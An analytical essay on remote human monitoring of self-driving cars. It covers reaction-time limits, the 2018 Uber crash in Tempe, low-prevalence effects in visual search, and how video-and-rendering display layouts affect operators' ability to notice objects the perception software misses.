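If somebody is watching when the ladder comes into view, the time left depends on the distance to the ladder, the speed and the brakes. Let d be the distance, v the speed, a the braking deceleration and δ the network delay in both directions. The latest moment at which the person can order the car to brake and still have it stop before the ladder is

t = d/v − v/(2a) − δ

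seconds after the ladder comes into view. The first term is the time the car would take to reach the ladder without braking. The second accounts for the braking distance, v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. With the ladder 60 metres ahead, it can travel another 44 metres, which takes about 3.2 seconds, before it must brake. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, so a round trip would take about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. McNamara defines this delay as the time needed to transmit a piece of information, so recording and encoding the video may add to it.

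A person cannot start to react until the ladder is recognisable, which may happen well after it first appears on the screen:

| Distance at which the operator recognises the ladder | Time left with no delay | With 0.3 s delay | With 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 2.7 s |
| 45 m | 2.1 s | 1.8 s | 1.6 s |
| 30 m | 1.0 s | 0.7 s | 0.5 s |
| 15 m | none | none | none |

With the camera from the first section, the ladder may not be recognisable until it is about fifteen metres away, too late for the car to stop in time. Speed also makes a large difference. At 72 km/h, recognising an object at sixty metres leaves only 1.3 seconds, even with no delay.

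A request would not solve this problem even if the car sent one when the ladder was sixty metres away. Waymo's average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", which could use up the whole 3.2 seconds. McNamara wrote that requests are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance, and Nalevanko made much the same point about Zoox. The calculation also assumes that the watcher can brake a moving car, but most of these companies do not allow their remote staff to do that.

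### Watching all the time

The trigger problem does not arise for someone already driving remotely, because they have to watch the video to steer. A safety driver is also supposed to watch throughout the drive, and can act without network delay.

How well this works seems to depend partly on what the person's hands are doing. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulated car that travelled at a fixed 50 km/h, which they could steer but not brake. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as it might if its software had failed to detect the motorcycle. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over.

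Drivers reacted sooner when they shared the steering, and the closest approach to the motorcyclist was less critical. Some of the difference in reaction time may arise because the researchers defined the start of a reaction differently in the two modes. They had also told the drivers that the automation might cause collisions, and a failure occurred in every automated run of under two minutes. A safety driver may go for days without seeing a failure, and people lose vigilance over such periods.

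### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her:

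| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
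| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second at that point, because of concerns about false alarms, and not to alert the driver when the delay began. The first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

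A rendering of the object list would have shown a mislabelled object in the road for more than five seconds. The driver's tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, so she had to check the software by looking through the windscreen. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

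The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. For the low end of that range, it calculated that the car would have stopped in time if the driver had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the preceding curve. That figure seems slightly low, because the investigators appear to have subtracted the whole stopping time, 2.1 seconds, from the time to impact, but a braking car covers only half the distance it would have covered at constant speed. The formula above gives about 2.7 seconds.

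A remote operator with a video feed would probably have had much less time. In recordings from the car's forward cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, starting with her white shoes. At the car's speed of about 44 mph, with full braking and a network delay of 0.3 seconds, an operator watching this footage live would have had about 0.6 seconds to order a stop. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the video suggested. In a test there, a police officer driving slowly could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

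Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The other, the "event tagger", sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, monitored the car's path and noted unusual events. After fitting a tablet that made these notes easier to enter, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more test cars. Drivers then had to look away from the road to use the tablet, though the driver in the crash was not using it just beforehand.

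The NTSB concluded that Uber's removal of the second person took away a layer of protection. This was a judgement about risk, and the investigators did not compare crash rates for one-person and two-person crews. The tagger's main job was to watch the laptop, so a tagger might well have missed Herzberg too. But the NTSB also saw the second person as a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities, and it seems very unlikely that she would have watched television for 39 minutes with a colleague beside her.

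When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. The one in the passenger seat now had to act as a second lookout as well as take notes, and Uber added real-time monitoring of the operators' attention. It limited the tests to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, also used two people. These accounts are several years old, so they are a poor guide to how companies staff test cars in 2026.

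### Objects that vanish for less than a second

Some omissions are too brief for even an attentive watcher to do much about. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a car following another on a highway to study attacks in which someone places an object near the road to confuse a car's lidar. They inserted the expected errors directly into the perception software's output, such as making the car in front briefly disappear from it, without staging the attacks physically or altering the lidar points.

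When perception lost the car in front for more than 0.4 seconds, the simulated car crashed in 27.3% of runs. It had no crashes in this scenario when perception worked normally. On average it began braking 0.6 seconds late, and the minimum time to collision fell from 1.9 seconds to 0.7. The crashes happened after the car in front had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a newly detected object. Uber's software had a similar weakness in the Tempe crash, where it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

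The percentage applies to a deliberately simple system. Its emergency braking used a fixed threshold of 1.2 seconds to collision, and its tracker matched objects between frames mainly by position and overlap. A tracker that kept predicting an object's position for half a second after losing it would probably have avoided many of these crashes. The simulation also does not show how often objects disappear in ordinary traffic, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

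In a 0.4-second dropout, the car in front stays in the video while its box disappears from the rendered view for about twelve video frames and then returns. With a network delay of 0.3 seconds, the box may be back on the monitored car's object list before the operator can react to its absence. An operator who noticed the flicker could still treat it as a warning, provided the rendering software had not smoothed it out.

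The car's own software could also respond to this kind of instability by slowing the car or alerting someone. Ganiuly and colleagues tested a set of safeguards that included slowing the car when perception became unstable, and found that together they reduced the risk of a collision. In Tempe, the software first changed its classification of Herzberg 5.2 seconds before the impact. An alert at that moment would have reached the safety driver about four seconds before the last point at which full braking could have stopped the car in time. Whether such an alert is practical depends on how often harmless objects also change class, because a driver who hears it every few minutes may stop looking up.

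## How well people notice what the rendering leaves out or mislabels

An operator watching a clear feed may fail to notice a ladder even when there is still time to stop the car. Psychologists have measured such misses with X-rays, luggage, camouflaged military targets and, more recently, dashcam video. Few of their participants had a second view to compare with the first, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to vehicle operators.

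### Checking labels and searching for omissions

When the drawing of a street shows fourteen objects, the operator can check their labels with fourteen comparisons, each time finding the same place in the feed and judging whether the thing there fits its label. If the drawing shows an ordinary bus where the feed shows a school bus with its stop sign out, the operator has at least looked at the right spot.

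To find an object the rendering has left out, the operator has to search the whole feed, because there is no list of candidates to check. With the camera from the first section, a ladder thirty metres away covers about 220 by 6 pixels, less than a thousandth of the picture. An operator who has found nothing after five seconds doesn't know whether another five would reveal something, and has to decide when to stop.

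Boxes around objects help with only part of this. In *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, Hulleman, Li and Wolfe had 20 people look for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background, with and without yellow boxes around all 24 letters. As the title states, the boxes directed attention to the letters without improving how people processed them. A box on a road display would likewise draw the operator's eyes to the school bus, but the operator would still depend on the picture to see the stop sign. The target in the experiment also had a box whenever the other letters did, while an object missed by a detector would have no box even when the objects around it did.

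### What rarity does to a careful observer

People also miss objects more often when those objects are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping, half-transparent objects. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. They also took much less time to decide correctly that a picture had no tool when tools were rare. Researchers call the increase in misses the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the share of pictures that contain a target.

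Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of such decisions, predicts a large effect even for an observer who makes the best possible use of the picture, so the effect need not come from carelessness.

In the model, each scene gives the observer an impression, of strength x, that a hazard is present. Across empty scenes, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across scenes with a hazard it has the same spread around a higher mean, d′, which measures how well the observer can tell the two kinds of scene apart. The observer reports a hazard whenever x exceeds a criterion, λ. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

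miss rate = Φ(λ − d′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(λ)

so a higher criterion means more misses and fewer false alarms. Let p be the prevalence and R the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The criterion with the lowest expected cost is

λ = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p) / (pR)]

With d′ = 2.5 and a miss counted as equally bad as a false alarm (R = 1), the observer misses 11% of hazards when half the scenes contain one, because the logarithm is zero and λ is 1.25. If one scene in a hundred contains a hazard, λ rises to 3.09 and the observer misses 72%.

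The observer sees just as well in the second case. In 10,000 scenes, 100 of which contain hazards, this observer makes about 82 mistakes (72 misses and 10 false alarms). An observer who kept λ at 1.25 would make more than a thousand mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms.

Of course, hitting a pedestrian is far worse than stopping for a shadow. For the same 10,000 scenes, the best criterion gives these results as the relative cost of a miss goes up:

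| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Hazards missed, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 10 |
| 10 | 37 | 150 |
| 99 | 11 | 1,046 |
| 1,000 | 1 or 2 | about 3,700 |

The observer has to treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm to get back to a miss rate of 11%, and then raises a false alarm in roughly one in nine empty scenes. An operator who did that would spend much of the day stopping cars unnecessarily.

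Only better sensitivity reduces both kinds of mistake at once. With d′ = 4 and equal costs, a viewer using the best criterion at 1% prevalence misses 20% of the hazards and raises about eight false alarms in the 9,900 empty scenes. A sharper picture or more time to study it could raise d′, so an assistant who looks at a stationary car's surroundings for ten seconds may do much better than the figures for d′ = 2.5.

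### Rare hazards in dashcam video

A d′ of about 2.5 is realistic for a quick glimpse of traffic. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed licensed drivers dashcam clips a third of a second long and asked whether each contained something they would need to respond to, such as a braking car, a pedestrian or an animal. The hazard clips ended just as the driver in the original video began to react. Sixteen people did one session in which half the clips contained a hazard and another in which 4% did. When hazards were rarer, their miss rate was 39.7% instead of 18.2% and their false-alarm rate was 1.4% instead of 8.6%, but their d′ hardly changed.

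A further 32 people did the same task at 10% and 1% prevalence. Here are both groups beside the model's ideal observer, with d′ = 2.5 and equal costs:

| Prevalence | Ideal observer misses | Participants missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 36% | 36.6% |
| 4% | 51% | 39.7% |
| 1% | 72% | 56.9% |

Each person saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so the last figure is rough.

People seem to have shifted their criterion in the same direction as the model's ideal criterion, but not as far. The first group's average criterion would have been ideal in the 4% session if a miss were about twice as bad as a false alarm, and in the 50% session if a false alarm were nearly twice as bad as a miss. The same 16 people did both sessions and are unlikely to have held both opinions, so it is more likely that they adjusted only partly for rarity.

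Overall accuracy was also a poor measure of performance in the 4% session. Someone who answered "no hazard" to every clip without looking would have been right 96% of the time, while the participants' average miss and false-alarm rates work out to an accuracy of about 97%. A company that graded its operators on the share of scenes they judged correctly could hardly tell a good operator from one who wasn't watching.

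The effect of prevalence on miss rates depended largely on feedback. In the sessions described so far, participants learned after every clip whether they had been right. Another 16 people got no feedback, and they missed 26.6% of hazards at 4% prevalence and 23.6% at 50%, rates too close to count as different. A group told only about the hazards they had missed had miss rates of 25.6% at 4% prevalence and 16.1% at 50%.

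A remote operator probably gets the opposite feedback. If the operator stops a car for a shadow, somebody will mention it, but if the operator overlooks a ladder and the car passes over it unharmed, perhaps nobody finds out. Kosovicheva and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary drivers, who know when they have braked for no reason. The researchers did not test this pattern of feedback, but it seems likely to make people report fewer objects.

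Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined the same responses with danger ratings from 0 to 1 that 48 other drivers had given the clips. In the group with full feedback, the rating at which people were as likely as not to report a hazard was 0.30 higher when hazards were rare, so something had to look considerably more dangerous before they would report it. The same shift would make viewers less likely to report a ladder lying flat, which they could take for a strip of tar.

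Even in the most dangerous quarter of the clips, people missed hazards at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%. Song and Wolfe also found a smaller shift (0.13) in the group without feedback, so a lack of feedback may weaken the effect without removing it.

### Other explanations and possible remedies

Kosovicheva and colleagues let 16 people change each answer before it counted, and the participants still missed 34.1% of the hazards at 4% prevalence, compared with 18.0% at 50%. The study tested some researchers' argument that people who almost never see a target press "no" out of habit and realise the mistake at once. Habit may still explain some misses of the most obvious hazards. Song and Wolfe found that when people could correct themselves, the gap in miss rates between low and high prevalence shrank to six percentage points for the most dangerous quarter of the clips and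 was no longer statistically reliable.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 people at 10% and 50% target prevalence. If they are right, regular breaks might help an operator more than any instruction about the consequences of errors.

Mind wandering alone cannot explain the dashcam results, though. Suppose people in the 4% session ignored some of the clips, answered "no hazard" to those, and otherwise behaved as they did in the 50% session. To lower their false alarm rate from 8.6% to 1.4%, they would have had to ignore about 84% of the clips, and they would then have missed 87% of the hazards instead of the 40% they did miss. A change in criterion fits those numbers far better, although half an hour of short clips is a much easier test of concentration than a night shift.

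In the experiment with 1% prevalence, half of the 32 participants read a notice that people often miss rare events and that they should look out for them. The notice made no measurable difference to how well they did.

The cost term in the formula suggests that changing what people stand to gain may work better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the effect, and the title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* names two more influences. False feedback would be awkward in a control room, where operators need to know what really happened. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites evidence of it in drivers and in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

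Professional experience doesn't seem to keep people from missing rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested mammography experts on the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade-press account of their work, reports that the experts missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical reading, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set with many cancers. A company that tests its operators on a reel full of planted omissions would probably likewise overestimate how many they notice in ordinary work.

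Some of the objects an operator must watch for are much rarer than hazards in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An operator who regularly notices when the rendering misses a traffic cone could therefore still be poor at noticing when it misses a rarer object, such as a ladder. The game's items may also have differed in how hard they were to see, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

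People also respond more slowly when hazards are rarer. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes two experiments with road video in which a warning could sound at the moment a hazard appeared. People took 0.28 seconds on average to respond to such a warning when every clip contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds when half the clips did.

The two experiments differed in other ways, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap. Still, the operator in the earlier example who recognised the ladder at 45 metres, with a 0.3-second delay, had only 1.8 seconds to order a stop. A 1.67-second response would use nearly all of that, and real operators would expect a hazard far less than half the time.

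### When marks point somewhere else

The people in the dashcam experiments saw only imagery, whereas an operator with both views also sees the rendering. That might make the operator worse than them at finding omissions, if the operator looks at the rendering's marks and neglects the rest of the picture. The operator can hardly be worse than someone who sees only the rendering, since the rendering alone never shows what it omits.

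Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, measured the effect of adding marks. Eight civilians and eight army personnel searched for camouflaged targets in hilly terrain shown across three walls of a small room. A simulated helmet display laid symbols over the terrain. For every tank, it showed an arrow pointing towards the tank and then a reticle once the tank was in view. It also marked half the land mines but no soldiers.

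One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, close to either a tank or a soldier. The device never had its own symbol. To compensate, the researchers gave it more contrast with the background than the other targets had and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else. Each person did ten blocks of twenty trials under each of two viewing conditions, so 40 of their 400 trials contained a device.

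Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They reported 72% of the devices near an unmarked soldier, but only 53% of those near a marked tank. But they found marked land mines much faster than unmarked ones, and just as accurately.

The scenery was visible in every trial, so the difference of 19 percentage points is evidence about the effect of adding marks to imagery and doesn't directly measure the effect of adding imagery to a drawing. If nobody could have found the device in a drawing that left it out, the imagery raised detection from zero to 53%, and detection might have been 72% without the marks.

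Some of the 19 points may come from the objects themselves. Every marked neighbour was a tank and every unmarked neighbour was a soldier, so a tank's appearance could have drawn people's eyes even without an arrow. The rules probably also contributed, because a trial ended with the first report. A participant who followed the arrow to the tank and reported it had no further chance to find the device.

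That rule makes the experiment a less pure test of perception but closer to a remote assistant's job, since an agent who answers the car's query about a double-parked van and closes the session has also stopped searching. In other respects, the laboratory task was easier than the agent's because participants knew what the device looked like, expected it in some trials, and viewed still scenes without compression.

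The result also suggests that, if the operator's display has marks, a miss rate measured with the feed alone would be too low to use in the joint-miss formula.

### Why more reliable marks can make omissions harder to catch

The reliability of the cues affects how people search. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, again found that cues helped people spot expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. People noticed more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) describes a similar experiment in which 16 military personnel flew an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, using cues that were right either 100% or 75% of the time.

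It makes sense to look around more when the marks are often wrong. Signal detection theory suggests another reason why good marks make omissions harder to catch, and it applies even if the marks don't distract anyone. An operator with only the feed has to decide whether a scene contains a hazard, but an operator with marks only has to decide whether it contains one the software missed, and missed hazards are much rarer than hazards in general.

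Suppose 10% of scenes contain a hazard and the software misses one hazard in a hundred. An operator looking only for the hazards the software missed will find one in 0.1% of scenes, rather than the 10% that contain any hazard. For an ideal observer with d′ = 2.5 who weighs misses and false alarms equally, that drop in prevalence raises the miss rate from 36% to 93%.

Now compare that software with a worse version that misses one hazard in ten. In 100,000 scenes there are 10,000 hazards:

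| Software misses | Hazards left for the operator | Operator catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard in 10 | 1,000 | 278 | 722 |
| 1 hazard in 100 | 100 | 6 or 7 | about 93 |

The better software is still much safer overall, but the operator catches almost none of its omissions, compared with more than a quarter of the first version's. A company could reasonably question whether the operator is worth the cost. A heavier penalty for misses would increase the share the operator catches in both rows, but it would also cause more false alarms. The calculation assumes that the omissions are as visible as other hazards, and it doesn't account for any clues the car's behaviour might provide.

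Wrong marks are a different problem from missing ones. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) studied imperfect cues in a head-mounted display with 56 people searching among 48 objects. The title suggests that the cues made the search faster and more accurate but were sometimes too persuasive. A wrong label on a road display could be persuasive in the same way, although finding a target among other objects is a different task from checking what a labelled object is.

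### Finding one hazard and missing the next

A first hazard is often enough to pull attention away from a second, even without an arrow. NC State's *When You Spot One Driving Hazard, You May Be Missing Another* describes experiments with traffic scenes that could contain one or two hazards. In the last experiment, 30 people had up to five seconds per scene. When the researchers told participants that a scene was unlikely to contain several hazards, they were 18% less likely to identify the less conspicuous hazard in scenes with two.

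Telling people that a scene probably contained several hazards made them look longer, but the figure was then 31%. The reason isn't obvious, but the extra time may have helped mainly with scenes that had a single faint hazard, which would widen the gap without making anyone worse at scenes with two.

The first hazard a remote assistant notices is usually whatever made the car ask for help. The ladder just beyond the double-parked van looked like nearly the best case for catching an error, but it is also the less conspicuous of two hazards. The assistant will see the van immediately and may feel that it explains the scene.

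Eye tracking helps explain such misses. *Did you look at the moose?* recorded where drivers, apparently eight of them, looked as they searched dashcam scenes for hazards. When the drivers got a scene wrong, they had usually not looked at the hazard or had looked too late. They seldom looked directly at a hazard in time and still missed it.

In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) review cases of this second kind of miss, in which people overlook clearly visible things, from typing errors to a cyclist at a junction. They argue that the processes behind these errors serve people well most of the time. A display that draws operators' eyes to the unmarked parts of the road could help a good deal if they mostly fail to look there, but it may achieve little if they already look at the ladder and don't register it.

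### Driving video that shows the software's mistakes

In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) used material closer to what a vehicle operator sees. They collected 277 clips that drivers had posted online, in which automated cars wandered in their lane, made a risky lane change, braked sharply or broke a traffic rule. Each clip showed the road through the windscreen and the car's central screen, which sometimes revealed that the software had misread an object or a lane line.

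The researchers ended 40 of these clips 0.4 seconds before the incident. Online participants with driving licences each watched one video. They rated how likely an emergency was and how dangerous it would be, both on seven-point scales, and described any event they thought might happen. Of the 189 people who saw a shortened clip, 61 expected something to go wrong.

The 68% is not the share of people who missed a perception error, because many of the incidents involved no such error and nobody asked the participants whether the car's screen matched the road. Every shortened clip led up to an incident, so we cannot calculate a false-alarm rate or d′, or tell whether some of the 61 expected trouble in any video a researcher asked them to judge.

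Even the share of people who foresaw an event is uncertain. People who watched the shortened clips and expected no event had to describe the weather and the road instead, and the researchers discarded the responses of those who got this wrong. They collected six responses per clip and kept 189 of 240 for the shortened versions, compared with 232 of 240 for the full versions, which had no such question. If all 51 responses discarded from the shortened versions came from people who expected no event, the share who foresaw one would fall from 32% to 25%.

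The ratings are more informative about mislabelled objects. Shortened clips with no visible vision error got an average likelihood rating of 3.94. Clips in which the software misread a lane line got 4.78, but those in which it misread an object got only 4.03. The danger ratings followed the same pattern, at 3.76 for no visible error, 4.05 for lane-line errors and 3.80 for object errors. The differences among the three groups were statistically significant, but nearly all of the variation came from the lane-line clips.

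People rated a scene with a visibly misread object almost exactly the same as one without. They may not have noticed the error. Or they may have noticed it and thought it harmless, since Xiang and colleagues found that people's overall sense of risk depended much more on how bad an incident would be than on how likely it was. An operator who reasons that way might see a mislabelled bus and do nothing about it.

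All the participants in this study could see both the road and the car's screen, so the study doesn't measure what either one adds. The simulator experiment by George and colleagues doesn't measure this either, because its drivers had no rendering to compare with the road.

To measure both effects, a researcher could delete some objects from the drawing and show operators the same scenes as a drawing alone, a feed alone, and both together. Comparing the combined view with the drawing alone would show how much the imagery helps, and comparing it with the feed alone would show the effect of the marks. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 72% versus 53% would take about 100 deleted objects per arrangement, or somewhat more because operators differ.

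At 1% prevalence, that means 10,000 scenes for each arrangement. Participants in the dashcam experiments got through about 500 clips in half an hour. At that rate, each arrangement would take twenty half-hour sessions. The real number would be higher, because people need more than a third of a second to compare two views.

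## Separate windows, overlays and views on demand

A designer can put the feed and the drawing side by side, draw one on top of the other, or hide one until the operator clicks to see it. The layout determines how far the operator's eyes have to move between the two and how much clutter surrounds the ladder. Researchers have compared several layouts, but mostly by timing people as they drove. None of the comparisons below counted how many objects missing from the drawing people noticed, so the choice rests largely on reasoning about how each layout works.

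### Adjacent windows

Side-by-side windows are the conventional arrangement. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists a display by Bodell and Gulliksson that shows 360-degree video, lidar data, a bird's-eye map and the planned path on two monitors. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024) describes tools that Cruise, Motional and Zoox presented between 2020 and 2023. Each had several video streams and an abstract picture of the road layout and recognised objects. In its letter to Senator Markey, Zoox did not specify which of the two its staff see, but its 2020 tool had both.

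To match an object across windows, the operator has to remember where it is relative to its surroundings, such as "in our lane, just past the second parked car", and find that place in the other window. If the system has missed a ladder, the ladder appears in the feed but the rendering shows bare road. The main advantage of this layout is that no graphics cover the ladder in the feed. But the operator can easily look at the wrong spot in the rendering, or never compare the two.

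The two pictures also have different viewpoints. On a map with north at the top, a ladder to the left of a southbound car appears to the right of the car's icon, so the operator must mentally rotate one picture before comparing them. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, counted at least four viewpoints in a conventional robot display. A map that turns with the vehicle avoids this mental rotation, but participants in the study by Wolf and colleagues criticised theirs for turning and wanted a fixed one.

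Nielsen and colleagues replaced the separate windows with a single 3D scene. Their software laid the robot's map or range readings on the floor, gave the obstacles some height, and placed the live video on a panel in front of a model of the robot, in the direction the camera was pointing. Eight people used each display to drive a real robot between cardboard boxes. They took 270 seconds on average with the 3D scene and 553 with separate windows, and had 6 collisions when using the scene and 83 when using the windows.

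*Comparing the Usefulness of Video and Map Information in Navigation Tasks* (Nielsen and Goodrich, 2006) describes another experiment, in which people drove with the map alone, the video alone, or both. With separate windows, people in a simulated maze were fastest with only the map, and adding the video slowed them down, while in a real building adding the map to the video made no difference to their times. With the 3D scene, adding the video didn't slow people down in simulation, and in the building they did better with both than with either alone. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separate windows compete for the operator's attention.

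These all measure driving. Their last experiment comes closer to testing whether people notice omissions, because 18 people had to search for things and identify them through the camera. In a simulated cave, they identified 21.1 places in six minutes with the 3D scene and 18.1 with the windows. In a real building, the number of objects they found did not differ significantly, though they spent 40.0 seconds on each object with the 3D scene and 44.5 with the windows. Participants knew they were searching and had no reason to think the map was wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how well anyone checks a map. The map would have been worth checking, because it came from a laser that scanned a flat plane a few inches above the floor and could have missed a ladder lying down.

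In the Munich study by Wolf and colleagues, seven teleoperation experts drove a one-tenth-scale car around a 30-metre indoor track, with the camera image and a map on separate displays. They either steered with a wheel or placed waypoints on the map and then set the speed. The median time was 80 seconds with the wheel, 101 with a mouse and keyboard, and 111 with a touchscreen, and nobody hit anything. The study compared input devices, so these results are little evidence about the layout and no evidence about missing objects.

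Two of the experts said they hardly used the map while steering because they were concentrating on the camera image. With the touchscreen, the focus moved to the map. If operators mostly watch the view they use to give commands, the tools from Cruise, Motional and Zoox have a weakness, because their operators place waypoints on the abstract picture, which doesn't show a ladder that the perception system missed.

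Wolf and colleagues recommend putting the image and the map on one screen, and report a suggestion to lay the information over the image where possible. One expert was irritated that the map didn't quite match reality, and took bends more widely than necessary as a result. This is a single remark, and the researchers had drawn the obstacles on the map by hand as blue boxes.

### Boxes on the video

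An overlay matches the object list to the camera image for the operator. The software calculates where each listed object's position falls in the image and draws a box there. A ladder missing from the list appears in the road with no box around it, so the operator can spot the omission without looking at a second window.

The marks can draw people's eyes away from unmarked things nearby, as the experiment with marked tanks and an unmarked nuclear device suggested. They can also cover what the operator needs to see. At sixty metres the ladder is two or three pixels high, so a two-pixel line at the bottom of a box around a car just beyond it could hide most of the ladder.

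Designers usually reduce clutter by drawing less. In *Where are the robots?*, Seo, Young and Irani found that small indicators inside the video kept operators about as aware of where other robots were as a separate mini-map did, and were less obtrusive. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* reports that pictures with only selected types of object coloured commonly supported hazard perception and situation awareness as well as a realistic view did, and sometimes better. Both results concern things the display was designed to show. If the colouring came from the car's own perception software, a pedestrian the software missed would lack the colour that made the other pedestrians easy to see.

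Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, have tested whether drawing boxes around other road users helps remote assistants. Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) report in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* that the boxes reduced collisions and improved situation awareness, particularly in fog, in an earlier experiment where people were asked to approve a difficult left turn. In the 2026 experiment, 37 people assisted a vehicle at a busy simulated junction, and boxes again compensated for poor visibility.

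Boxes help most in fog, which is also when their mistakes are hardest to catch from the video. An assistant who can barely see the far side of the junction will treat a gap between boxes as a gap in the traffic. Schrank and colleagues set out to measure decision times, distances to oncoming vehicles, collisions, situation awareness, workload and usability, but their hypotheses didn't cover whether people would notice a road user without a box.

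To avoid clutter, the earlier DLR display boxed only the road users that mattered to the turn. This makes the check much weaker, because the operator can't tell whether a cyclist without a box was missed by the software or detected and classified as irrelevant. A faint dot on every detected object, with full boxes for the relevant ones, would distinguish the two cases but add a little clutter.

### Boxes that lag behind the picture

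At 30 km/h a car covers 8.33 metres a second. If the video frame is 150 milliseconds older than the object list, the car moves 8.33 × 0.15 = 1.25 metres between the two, so the box for a stationary object appears 1.25 metres too close to the car.

How bad this looks depends on the distance. A point on a flat road D metres ahead appears f × h ÷ D pixels below the horizon, where h is the camera's height and f its focal length in pixels. The camera in the ladder example is 1.8 metres up and has a focal length of about 1,660 pixels, which gives these errors:

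| Distance to the object | Box too low | Box too far out, for an object 3 m to the side |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1 pixel | 2 pixels |
| 30 m | 4 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 15 m | 18 pixels | 30 pixels |
| 10 m | 43 pixels | 71 pixels |

At sixty metres, nobody would notice the offset. At fifteen metres, the ladder is about 15 pixels high, and a tight box drawn 18 pixels too low would miss it completely. The operator would see an unmarked ladder above an empty box, even though the software had located the ladder correctly.

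Turning makes the error much larger. A car turning at 20 degrees a second rotates 3 degrees in 150 milliseconds. That shifts boxes near the middle of the picture sideways by nearly 90 pixels, however far away the objects are.

When a delay shifts the boxes in an overlay slightly off their objects, operators will probably learn to ignore the offset. They could then overlook an object the software missed if it lies next to a detected one. If the software has detected a traffic cone but not the ladder beside it, the cone's displaced box may look as though it belongs to the ladder. The same delay would hardly matter in separate windows, because operators don't compare positions there to the nearest pixel.

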